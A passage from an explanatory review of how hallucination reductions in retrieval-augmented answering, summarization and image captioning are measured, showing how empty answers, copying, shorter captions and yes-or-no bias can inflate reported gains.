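- Non-empty rate is K / N.
- Non-vacuous factuality is S / K.
- Sufficient correctness is U / N.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is U / U₀.

Non-empty rate is the same as coverage, and non-vacuous factuality is one minus risk, where an answer counts as wrong if any of its claims is unsupported. Empirical factuality is therefore one minus the product of coverage and risk, so the conformal guarantee limits the error rate over all questions, not risk, which is the error rate among non-empty answers.

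The two sufficiency measures account for answers that are true but don't answer the question. If the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born and the filter leaves only the claim that he was the 16th president, the answer is non-empty and fully supported but not sufficient. The conditional version counts only answers that were sufficient before filtering, which separates the filter's losses from the model's. If 80 of 100 original answers were sufficient and 40 still are after filtering, sufficient correctness is 40% and the conditional figure is 50%.

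Chen and colleagues gave the model a reference text containing the information it needed, so an empty answer in their experiments is a failure rather than sensible caution. At high factuality targets, the filter removed many true claims with every confidence score they tried. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, factuality dropped well below the target because the calibration answers no longer resembled the test answers. Adding the same share of false claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but the non-empty rate fell sharply. The scores couldn't distinguish the false claims from the true ones, so the filter met the target by emptying more answers.

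The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. Two graduate students who checked 200 claims for the study agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the automatic judge, GPT-5 nano, agreed with each student on about 77%. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person on this task, but these rates leave a lot of room for disagreement about whether an answer is "fully supported".

### Mostly empty answers at a 95% target

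In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied the filter to a system that searches up to three times per question and rewrites its query after each search. They ran two models on 60 questions from each of three datasets, using 30 to calibrate the filter and the other 30 to test it, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

Their confidence score comes from Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*. For a claim c, a question x and retrieved documents d, it is

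R(c) = max(0, max over d of sim(x, d) · sim(c, d))

where sim is a measure of similarity in meaning. A claim scores highly if it resembles a document that is itself close to the question. This is cheap to compute, but a claim with one wrong date may resemble the document almost as closely as the correct claim does.

At a 95% target, 97.20% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to HotpotQA questions counted as fully supported. Only 10.80% of the answers were non-empty, and 78.48% of those were fully supported. Out of 1,000 answers, that means 892 were empty, about 85 were non-empty and fully supported, and about 23 contained an unsupported claim. Counting the empty answers as successes gives 977 out of 1,000, or 97.7%, which is close to the reported 97.20%.

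The half-point difference from the published 97.20% probably arises because the researchers averaged each percentage separately over the 100 splits, which contained different numbers of non-empty answers. The published figure implies that 28 of the 108 non-empty answers were flawed, so about 74% would be fully supported. On either calculation, more than nine in ten of the successes were empty, and about one in four or five of the answers a user would see contained an unsupported claim.

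The results for the other targets show how this happened. The three middle columns are shares of all questions, calculated from the published rates.

| Target | Empty | Non-empty, fully supported | Non-empty, with an unsupported claim | Fully supported share of non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 76.9% |
| 85% | 34.3% | 53.6% | 12.1% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 48.2% | 43.4% | 8.4% | 83.8% |
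| 92.5% | 67.5% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 85.1% |
| 95% | 89.2% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 78.5% |

The remaining answers became more reliable as the target rose to 92.5%, but the last step lost most of that improvement. The strictest filter did hardly better than emptying answers from the 80% target at random until 10.8% were left. With random emptying, 76.9% of the remaining answers would have been fully supported, and overall support would have been 97.5%.

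The fall at the end may be partly chance, since 10.8% of 30 test answers is only about three. The calibration set is also so small that the formula gives position 30 of 30 for the 95% target. A single confident false claim among the calibration answers therefore sets the threshold for everything else.

The same model did much better on TriviaQA. At the 95% target, 48% of its answers were non-empty, and 95% of those were fully supported. Overall support was roughly 95% to 98% for all six combinations of model and dataset, so it would not have shown the difference between this result and the one on HotpotQA by itself.

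### A real gain at a high price

Rehman and Yeh's *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026) repeated the experiment with agentic retrieval, where the model decides after each search whether to search again. It used the same filter and a test of the same size. The score changed slightly, because each document's relevance was now measured against the query that found it, which might not be the user's original question.

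The table gives the results for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on Natural Questions, calculated in the same way.

| Target | Empty | Non-empty, fully supported | Non-empty, with an unsupported claim | Fully supported share of non-empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 65.3% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 20.7% | 61.9% | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| 85% | 37.0% | 51.8% | 11.2% | 82.2% |
| 90% | 48.6% | 43.4% | 7.9% | 84.5% |
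| 92.5% | 64.2% | 30.8% | 5.0% | 86.2% |
| 95% | 82.8% | 15.4% | 1.9% | 89.1% |

Between no filter and the 95% target, the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose from 65.33% to 89.14%, while the share of answers that were non-empty fell from 100% to 17.23%. Emptying answers at random to the same rate would have raised overall support, which counts empty answers as supported, from 65% to 94%, close to the filter's 98%. But it would have left support among non-empty answers at 65%, so the filter's gain on that measure can't come from counting empty answers as supported.

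Shorter answers could account for some of the gain, since the non-empty ones kept only about 62% of their claims on average. But the share of individual claims that were supported also rose, from 76% to 90%. Deleting claims at random would not be expected to change that share, so the filter was better than chance at choosing which claims to delete.

Fully supported answers fell from 65.3% of questions to 15.4%, a loss of about three quarters. Most of that loss came at the stricter targets. The 80% target halved the number of flawed answers and removed only 3.4 percentage points of fully supported ones. Raising the target to 95% removed another 15.5 points of flawed answers and 46.5 points of fully supported ones, which is worthwhile only if a flawed answer does more than three times as much harm as a fully supported one does good.

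These percentages rest on few answers, since 17% of 60 questions at the 95% target is about ten, and the 100 splits reuse the same generated answers. GPT-6 Luna also judged whether its own claims were supported, which could make all the rates too favourable. The direction of the result is more certain, because the fully supported share of non-empty answers rose in all six combinations of model and dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B on the same Natural Questions subset, that share rose from 65% to 91%, with 21% of answers non-empty.

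A better confidence score should let the filter remove unsupported claims while deleting fewer true ones. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Response*, combine scores from several language models and calibrate separately for different groups, which also addresses the problem of a guarantee that holds only on average. They report that their filter met the requested level while keeping substantially more claims than earlier filters. Comparing claims kept at the same target is a fair test of a filter, but the comparison also needs the non-empty rate, because two filters can keep the same number of claims and leave very different numbers of people without an answer.

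## Summaries that copy more and captions that name less

Summarization and image captioning systems can lower their error rates in ways that don't look like abstention. A summarizer can copy the article's words, which are unlikely to contradict it. A captioning system can name the person and the bicycle in a photograph and leave out objects it identifies with less confidence. Researchers in both fields have built controls much like matched coverage. They change the baseline in some simple way until it copies as much, or names as many objects, as the new method, and then compare the errors.

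### A control curve for copying

A summary is faithful if the article supports everything in it. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) asked whether methods said to improve faithfulness had merely made summaries copy more. They measured copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that also appear in the article. This is unrelated to coverage in the sense of how many questions a system answers.

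To build the control, they sorted training examples by how much the human-written summary copied from the article, split them into quarters and trained a separate BART language model on each quarter. They did not train any of these models specifically to be faithful. For an article on how to outsource work, the model that copied most wrote "Look for contractors and freelancers to bid on the work", using only words from the article, while the model that copied least wrote "Conduct an initial search for qualified contractors and freelancers."

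Three crowd workers then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles, and the faithfulness score is the share of "faithful" judgments. Gigaword pairs the first sentence of a news article with its headline, and Wikihow pairs a paragraph of instructions with a one-sentence summary.

| Training summaries | Gigaword: copied | Gigaword: faithful | Wikihow: copied | Wikihow: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
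| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 81.3% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | 80.4% | 87.6% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.2% |

The paper's own table of these models seems to have the two Wikihow columns swapped, so the order here follows its other tables.

A line through the four points shows how faithful a summarizer becomes just by copying more. Ladhak and colleagues compared this line with a baseline trained on all the data and with two published methods, Loss Truncation and DAE. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and DAE trains only on the words that a factuality checker accepts. The last column of the table below is a straight-line estimate between the control models.

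| Dataset | System | Copied | Faithful | Control at equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| | Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| | DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| | Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Wikihow | Baseline | 82.8% | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| | Loss Truncation | 84.9% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| | DAE | 84.2% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| | Selector | 78.7% | 87.8% | 86.7% |

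Both published methods beat the baseline on both datasets, but only DAE beat the control, and only on Wikihow. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from extra copying.

Copying explains little of Loss Truncation's faithfulness gain on Gigaword. The method copied 3.4 points more than the baseline, which corresponds to only about 0.6 points of faithfulness on that part of the curve, but its faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. Most of this gain was possible because the baseline was almost 4 points below the curve. The method is still unimpressive, since training on a well-chosen quarter of the data would have worked at least as well. The baseline may have been weak because the freest human summaries in its training data contain details missing from the articles.

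The smaller gaps may be due to chance. DAE leads by 0.3 points on Wikihow, but its score there, from 200 summaries with three judgments each, has a sampling error of at least 1.3 points.

The selector is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes the summaries that the four control models wrote for an article, scores each with a classifier trained on the human judgments, and picks the one that copies least among those scoring above a threshold. It was about 2.5 points above the control on Gigaword and 1.2 on Wikihow. The gain comes entirely from choosing better among the control models' summaries. On Gigaword, the selector was also above the curve at five other thresholds, by up to 2.8 points.

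A better classifier could do much more. When the researchers used the human judgments to choose among the four Gigaword summaries, 98% of judgments of the chosen summaries were "faithful", with only 64% of words copied. That score is inflated because the same judgments chose and graded the summaries, but it shows that the candidates usually included a faithful summary with less copying.

### A 30% gain for a 7% loss

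Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, left the trained model alone and changed how it picks each word. The usual method, beam search, keeps several partial summaries at once and finishes with the most probable. Their lookahead method also completes the summary from each candidate word and checks the result against the article. The score of a candidate is

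log P(summary so far | article) + w · h(completed summary, article)

where h is an automatic measure of faithfulness and w is its weight.

On 200 articles from the news dataset XSum, human raters found no factual error in 56.5% of the lookahead summaries, compared with 43.5% for beam search, a relative gain of 29.89%. An automatic score of abstractiveness, which measures how far a summary departs from the article's wording, fell by 7.27%. Wan and colleagues point out that the gain is four times the loss.

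The ratio is not very informative because the two percentages are on unrelated scales. The share of error-free summaries started low, which makes the relative gain look large, but the same change is a 23% fall in the share of flawed summaries. A better test would be whether copying alone could have produced as large a gain, but the paper has no control curve for XSum.

The Gigaword curve gives a rough estimate of how much copying improves faithfulness. From the second control model to the third, faithfulness rises by 9% in relative terms while the share of new words falls by 33%. At that rate, a 7% loss of abstractiveness would come with a gain of about 2%. Most of the 30% gain therefore probably didn't come from copying, although XSum summaries have far more errors to remove and the two measures of abstractiveness differ.

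The gain doesn't seem to come from including less information either, since raters who compared five decoding methods found the lookahead summaries the most informative. When the researchers added abstractiveness to h, the summaries copied less and faithfulness fell slightly, so an operator can choose how much faithfulness to give up for less copying.

### Invented objects and missing ones

Most work on hallucination in image captions uses a measure called CHAIR. The model describes photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds, and a program searches the caption for the names of objects of these kinds. CHAIR has two versions, and object recall is the natural measure to report alongside both.

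- CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that refer to something absent from the picture.
- CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.
- Object recall is the share of the objects in the picture that the caption names.

CHAIRi is one minus precision so, like claim precision in text, it doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Suppose a picture contains five kinds of object and a caption mentions four of them, plus two that aren't there. The caption's CHAIRi is 33% and its recall is 80%. If the last sentence contained both false objects and one true one, deleting it would lower CHAIRi to zero and recall to 60%.

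Repeating a correctly named object also lowers CHAIRi. A caption that correctly mentions a person five times and mentions a nonexistent dog once has a CHAIRi of 17%, although half the kinds of object it names are not in the image. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) found that 57% to 65% of object mentions in COCO captions repeat something already named. Lee therefore also reports a distinct-object rate, which counts each kind of object once per caption.

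Lee tested four public models made by applying DPO-style preference training to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open vision-language model. They differ mainly in where the preferences came from. RLAIF-V used feedback from another AI model, CHAIR-DPO used CHAIR scores, CSR used the model's own ratings, and HA-DPO used rejected captions with deliberately inserted errors. Each model described the same 500 photographs.

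| Model | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Object recall | Kinds of object named | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 26.4% | 80.5% | 3.2 | 90 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 7.4% | 68.4% | 2.2 | 93 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 7.3% | 65.1% | 2.1 | 78 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 11.4% | 66.0% | 2.2 | 75 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 21.5% | 76.2% | 2.8 | 84 |

All four models mention fewer absent objects and fewer present ones. When Lee combined distinct-object precision and recall in an F-score, no model was significantly better than the original. A fifth model, POVID, kept its recall. But its CHAIRi was only 0.7 points lower, which could be chance, and its CHAIRs was 11 points higher.

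### Stopping the original model earlier

To find out how much of the gain the original model could match by saying less, Lee made it stop sooner. At every step, a language model scores each possible next token, including one that ends the text. Lee added a constant b to the score of the end token. If the model always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), the result is the original caption cut off at the first step where

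log P(end) + b ≥ log P(best other token)

A single run therefore gives the captions for every positive b, which are enough to plot CHAIRi against recall. Lee used half of the photographs to choose the b at which the original model's recall matched the trained model's, then compared the two models on the other half.

| Model | Fall in CHAIRi | Fall left at equal recall | Reproduced by stopping, equal recall | Reproduced by stopping, equal length |
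|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 11.0 points | 4.3 points | 61% | 0% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.5 points | 2.4 points | 77% | 14% |
| CSR | 8.9 points | 1.3 points | 86% | 22% |

On another 500 photographs, stopping at equal recall reproduced 58%, 61% and 74% of the gains. HA-DPO had no measurable gain left in either set of photographs.

RLAIF-V's remaining gain looks genuine. At equal recall, 14.8% of its captions mention an absent object, compared with 22.4% for the stopped original. Lee also had each trained model score the original model's captions. RLAIF-V reduced the log-probability of absent objects by 4.2 more than that of present ones, and this difference shrank to 0.9 when the model was given the wrong photograph. For the other three models, the difference was at most 0.5 and didn't depend on being given the right photograph.

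CSR's remaining gain, a lower CHAIRi at equal recall, probably comes from repetition. At that recall, its captions contain 6.2 object mentions on average, against 4.3 for the stopped original. Multiplying by CHAIRi gives slightly more false mentions per caption for CSR, about 0.34 against 0.29.

The stopping curve may also be a weak baseline, just as a poor confidence score is in a matched-coverage test. When Lee asked the original model for a brief description, its CHAIRi was 11.5% at a recall of 79%, compared with 13.2% on the curve at the same recall. The difference on these photographs could be due to chance, but a similar difference on a second benchmark, AMBER, was statistically significant. A better way of making the original model write less might reproduce even more of the gains.

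### Why equal length isn't enough

RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the original model's, but they name 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Researchers have long known that longer captions contain more invented objects, so the obvious control is to compare captions of equal length, but this does not correct for the drop in objects named. When stopped early, the original model reaches the same recall as RLAIF-V in 52 words instead of 93.

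The extra words mostly refer to objects the caption has already named. Lee tried to recover the missing objects by lowering the score of the end token so that the trained models wrote more. While at most 5% of captions hit the length limit, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR regained only 2%, 9% and 4% of their lost recall, and at least 94% of the added object mentions were repeats. For example, RLAIF-V added "Overall, the image captures a lovely moment between a bride and groom" to a caption that had already named the cake, the person and the tie.

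The trained models therefore leave objects out and keep writing, rather than simply stopping sooner. Early stopping shows how easily the original model could have reached a similar result, but it doesn't explain what training changed, and Lee doesn't claim that it does.

Some of the missing objects are easy to recover, because the original model's caption of the same picture names almost half of those that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR miss. Lee added the ones that the original model was most confident about to the three models' captions, in sentences such as "There is also a handbag in the image." Lee fixed the confidence thresholds on the first 500 photographs and applied them to the second 500. The added sentences brought all three models within one point of the original's recall, with distinct-object rates of 21.6%, 25.0% and 25.8%, compared with 26.9% for the original.

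More than half of the appended objects were not in the picture, so most of the original gain disappeared. Only the restored RLAIF-V kept a clear advantage over the stopping curve at the same recall (3.1 points). CHAIR-DPO also had a clear advantage at a recall halfway between those of the trained and original models.

These results all come from one original model and one prompt, "Please describe this image in detail." Newer vision-language models may lose less recall when developers train them on preferences.

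### Two defences based on length

Two other papers from 2026 acknowledge that their methods lower recall and argue that shorter captions don't explain the improvement. Both use LLaVA-1.5.

Attention heads are the model components that determine which parts of the input affect the next word. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, looked for heads that gave little weight to the picture when the model invented an object. They trained only 32 of the 1,024 heads, and also penalized object words whenever those heads gave little weight to the picture. CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, object recall from 78% to 70%, and average length from 61 words to 30. The training encouraged short captions because its preferred examples were COCO's short human captions.

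Sandhu and colleagues defend their result by giving both systems the same maximum length. With a limit of 64 tokens, CHAIRs was 28.0% for the original model and 21.5% for their trained model. With 128 tokens, it was 51.3% and 21.5%. The shared limit rules out a difference in permitted length as the cause, but it shortens only the captions that reach it. At 64 tokens, the original model still wrote 50 words and the trained one 28, and they concede that the lengths don't match.

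The gap grows with the token limit mainly because the original model keeps writing. Comparing the models at different limits gives captions closer in length. The trained model wrote 44 words on average at 128 tokens, with a CHAIRi of 9.2%, while the original wrote 50 at 64 tokens, with a CHAIRi of 10.7%. This comparison shrinks the 30-point gap in CHAIRs at 128 tokens to 6.5 points, and the gap in CHAIRi from almost 9 points to 1.5. They don't report recall at these limits, so some of the remaining gap could come from the trained model naming fewer objects.

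The share of the trained model's captions with an invented object fell from 23.0% at a limit of 80 tokens to 21.5% at 128. Under greedy decoding, a higher limit can only extend a caption, so this share should never fall. The drop suggests that the runs differed in more than the limit.

In a second control, training 32 randomly chosen heads from the same layers left CHAIRs at 40.0%, the same as the baseline on those images, while training the selected heads lowered it to 10.0%. This is good evidence that the selected heads affect how many objects the model invents. Sandhu and colleagues note that it doesn't show whether the model describes pictures better or just mentions less.

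*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that detects and dampens abrupt changes in the model's internal state between layers or between words, without changing the model's weights. CHAIRi fell from 13.3% to 7.3%, object recall from 80.6% to 72.0%, and average length from 100 to 89. The number of false mentions per 100 tokens also fell, from 1.12 to 0.58.

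If shortening had removed true and false mentions evenly throughout the text, this rate would have stayed the same, so the control rules out length alone as the explanation. But the later parts of a caption contain more errors, so stopping early also lowers the rate. In Lee's figures, the original model's full captions contain about 1.19 false mentions per 100 words. When the captions are cut off where their recall matches RLAIF-V's, they contain about 0.68, a fall of 43% with no improvement in the model. Yu and colleagues report a fall of 48%.

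Their recall fell less than RLAIF-V's, so stopping wouldn't explain quite that much. On Lee's curve, lowering recall from 80.5% to 72% reduces CHAIRi by about 5 points, while their method reduced it by 6. The two papers used different photographs, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests a small part of the gain would remain at equal recall. None of these length controls keeps the number of true objects in the caption constant.

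### Answering "yes" more often

Some tests of object hallucination don't use captions. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer to half of them is yes. The model answers every question, so its coverage is always 100% and abstention can't affect the score. A model can still change its score by answering yes more often.

Contrastive decoding did well on POPE. Its best-known form, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on the real picture and on a noisy copy, then lowers the scores of answers that the noisy copy makes more likely. The idea is that the model will hallucinate when the picture is barely visible, so lowering those scores should remove the hallucinations.

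Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, examined the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B under greedy decoding. The last two columns below are out of 100 questions and are calculated from their accuracy and "yes" rates.

| Question set | Decoding | Accuracy | "Yes" answers | Right "yes" answers | False "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | Greedy | 87.1% | 39.2% | 38.2 | 1.1 |
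| | VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 42.5 | 3.9 |
| GQA, adversarial objects | Greedy | 80.9% | 54.0% | 42.5 | 11.6 |
| | VCD | 78.0% | 63.3% | 45.7 | 17.7 |

VCD made the model say yes more often. This raised accuracy on the COCO questions, where the original model said yes too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA questions, where the model already said yes too often. In both sets, the model claimed to see absent objects more often with VCD than without it, which is the error VCD was meant to prevent.

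Yin and colleagues attribute the shift to the noisy copy of the image. The model mostly answers no when it can't make out a picture, so subtracting that tendency pushes the final answer towards yes. As a check, they tried sham methods unrelated to hallucination, such as asking the model to answer yes if possible, or changing close calls to yes. They report that these gained about as much as contrastive decoding.

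Many published gains used a different baseline, in which the model samples its answer at random according to the probabilities. Contrastive decoding includes a rule that discards any token y unless

P(y) ≥ β · max P

where max P is the probability of the likeliest token and β is usually 0.1. In one example, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8% when asked about a cell phone that isn't there. Plain sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. The rule discards "yes", because 8.8% is below a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers correctly, exactly as it would under greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues report that this rule alone accounts for nearly all of the gain over sampling.

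A low baseline can exaggerate the gains of other methods too. Yu and colleagues report that their method raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy on COCO from 79.8% to 87.3%, but Lee measured 86.9% for the original model. Against Lee's figure, the gain would be 0.4 points. The reason for the lower baseline is unclear, since Yu and colleagues say they used greedy decoding by default. On the four newer models they tested, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points.

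VCD shows little sign of helping with captions either. Lee found that it raised the original model's CHAIRi from 14.4% to 15.0% with recall unchanged. Yu and colleagues found that CHAIRi rose by 2.5 points while recall fell by about 3 points, and Sandhu and colleagues found a higher CHAIRi with VCD at all three length limits.

Preference training can move the yes-or-no threshold in the opposite direction. On POPE's random COCO questions, RLAIF-V answered "yes" 33.5% of the time, compared with 40.6% for the original model, and its accuracy was 5.6 points lower. Lee matched the original model's "yes" rate to that of each trained model by adding a constant to its preference for "yes" over "no". This reproduced the accuracy of all four trained models to within 0.8 points. RLAIF-V, the model with the best evidence of real improvement in captions, therefore looks worse than the original on POPE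 largely because it answers "no" more often.
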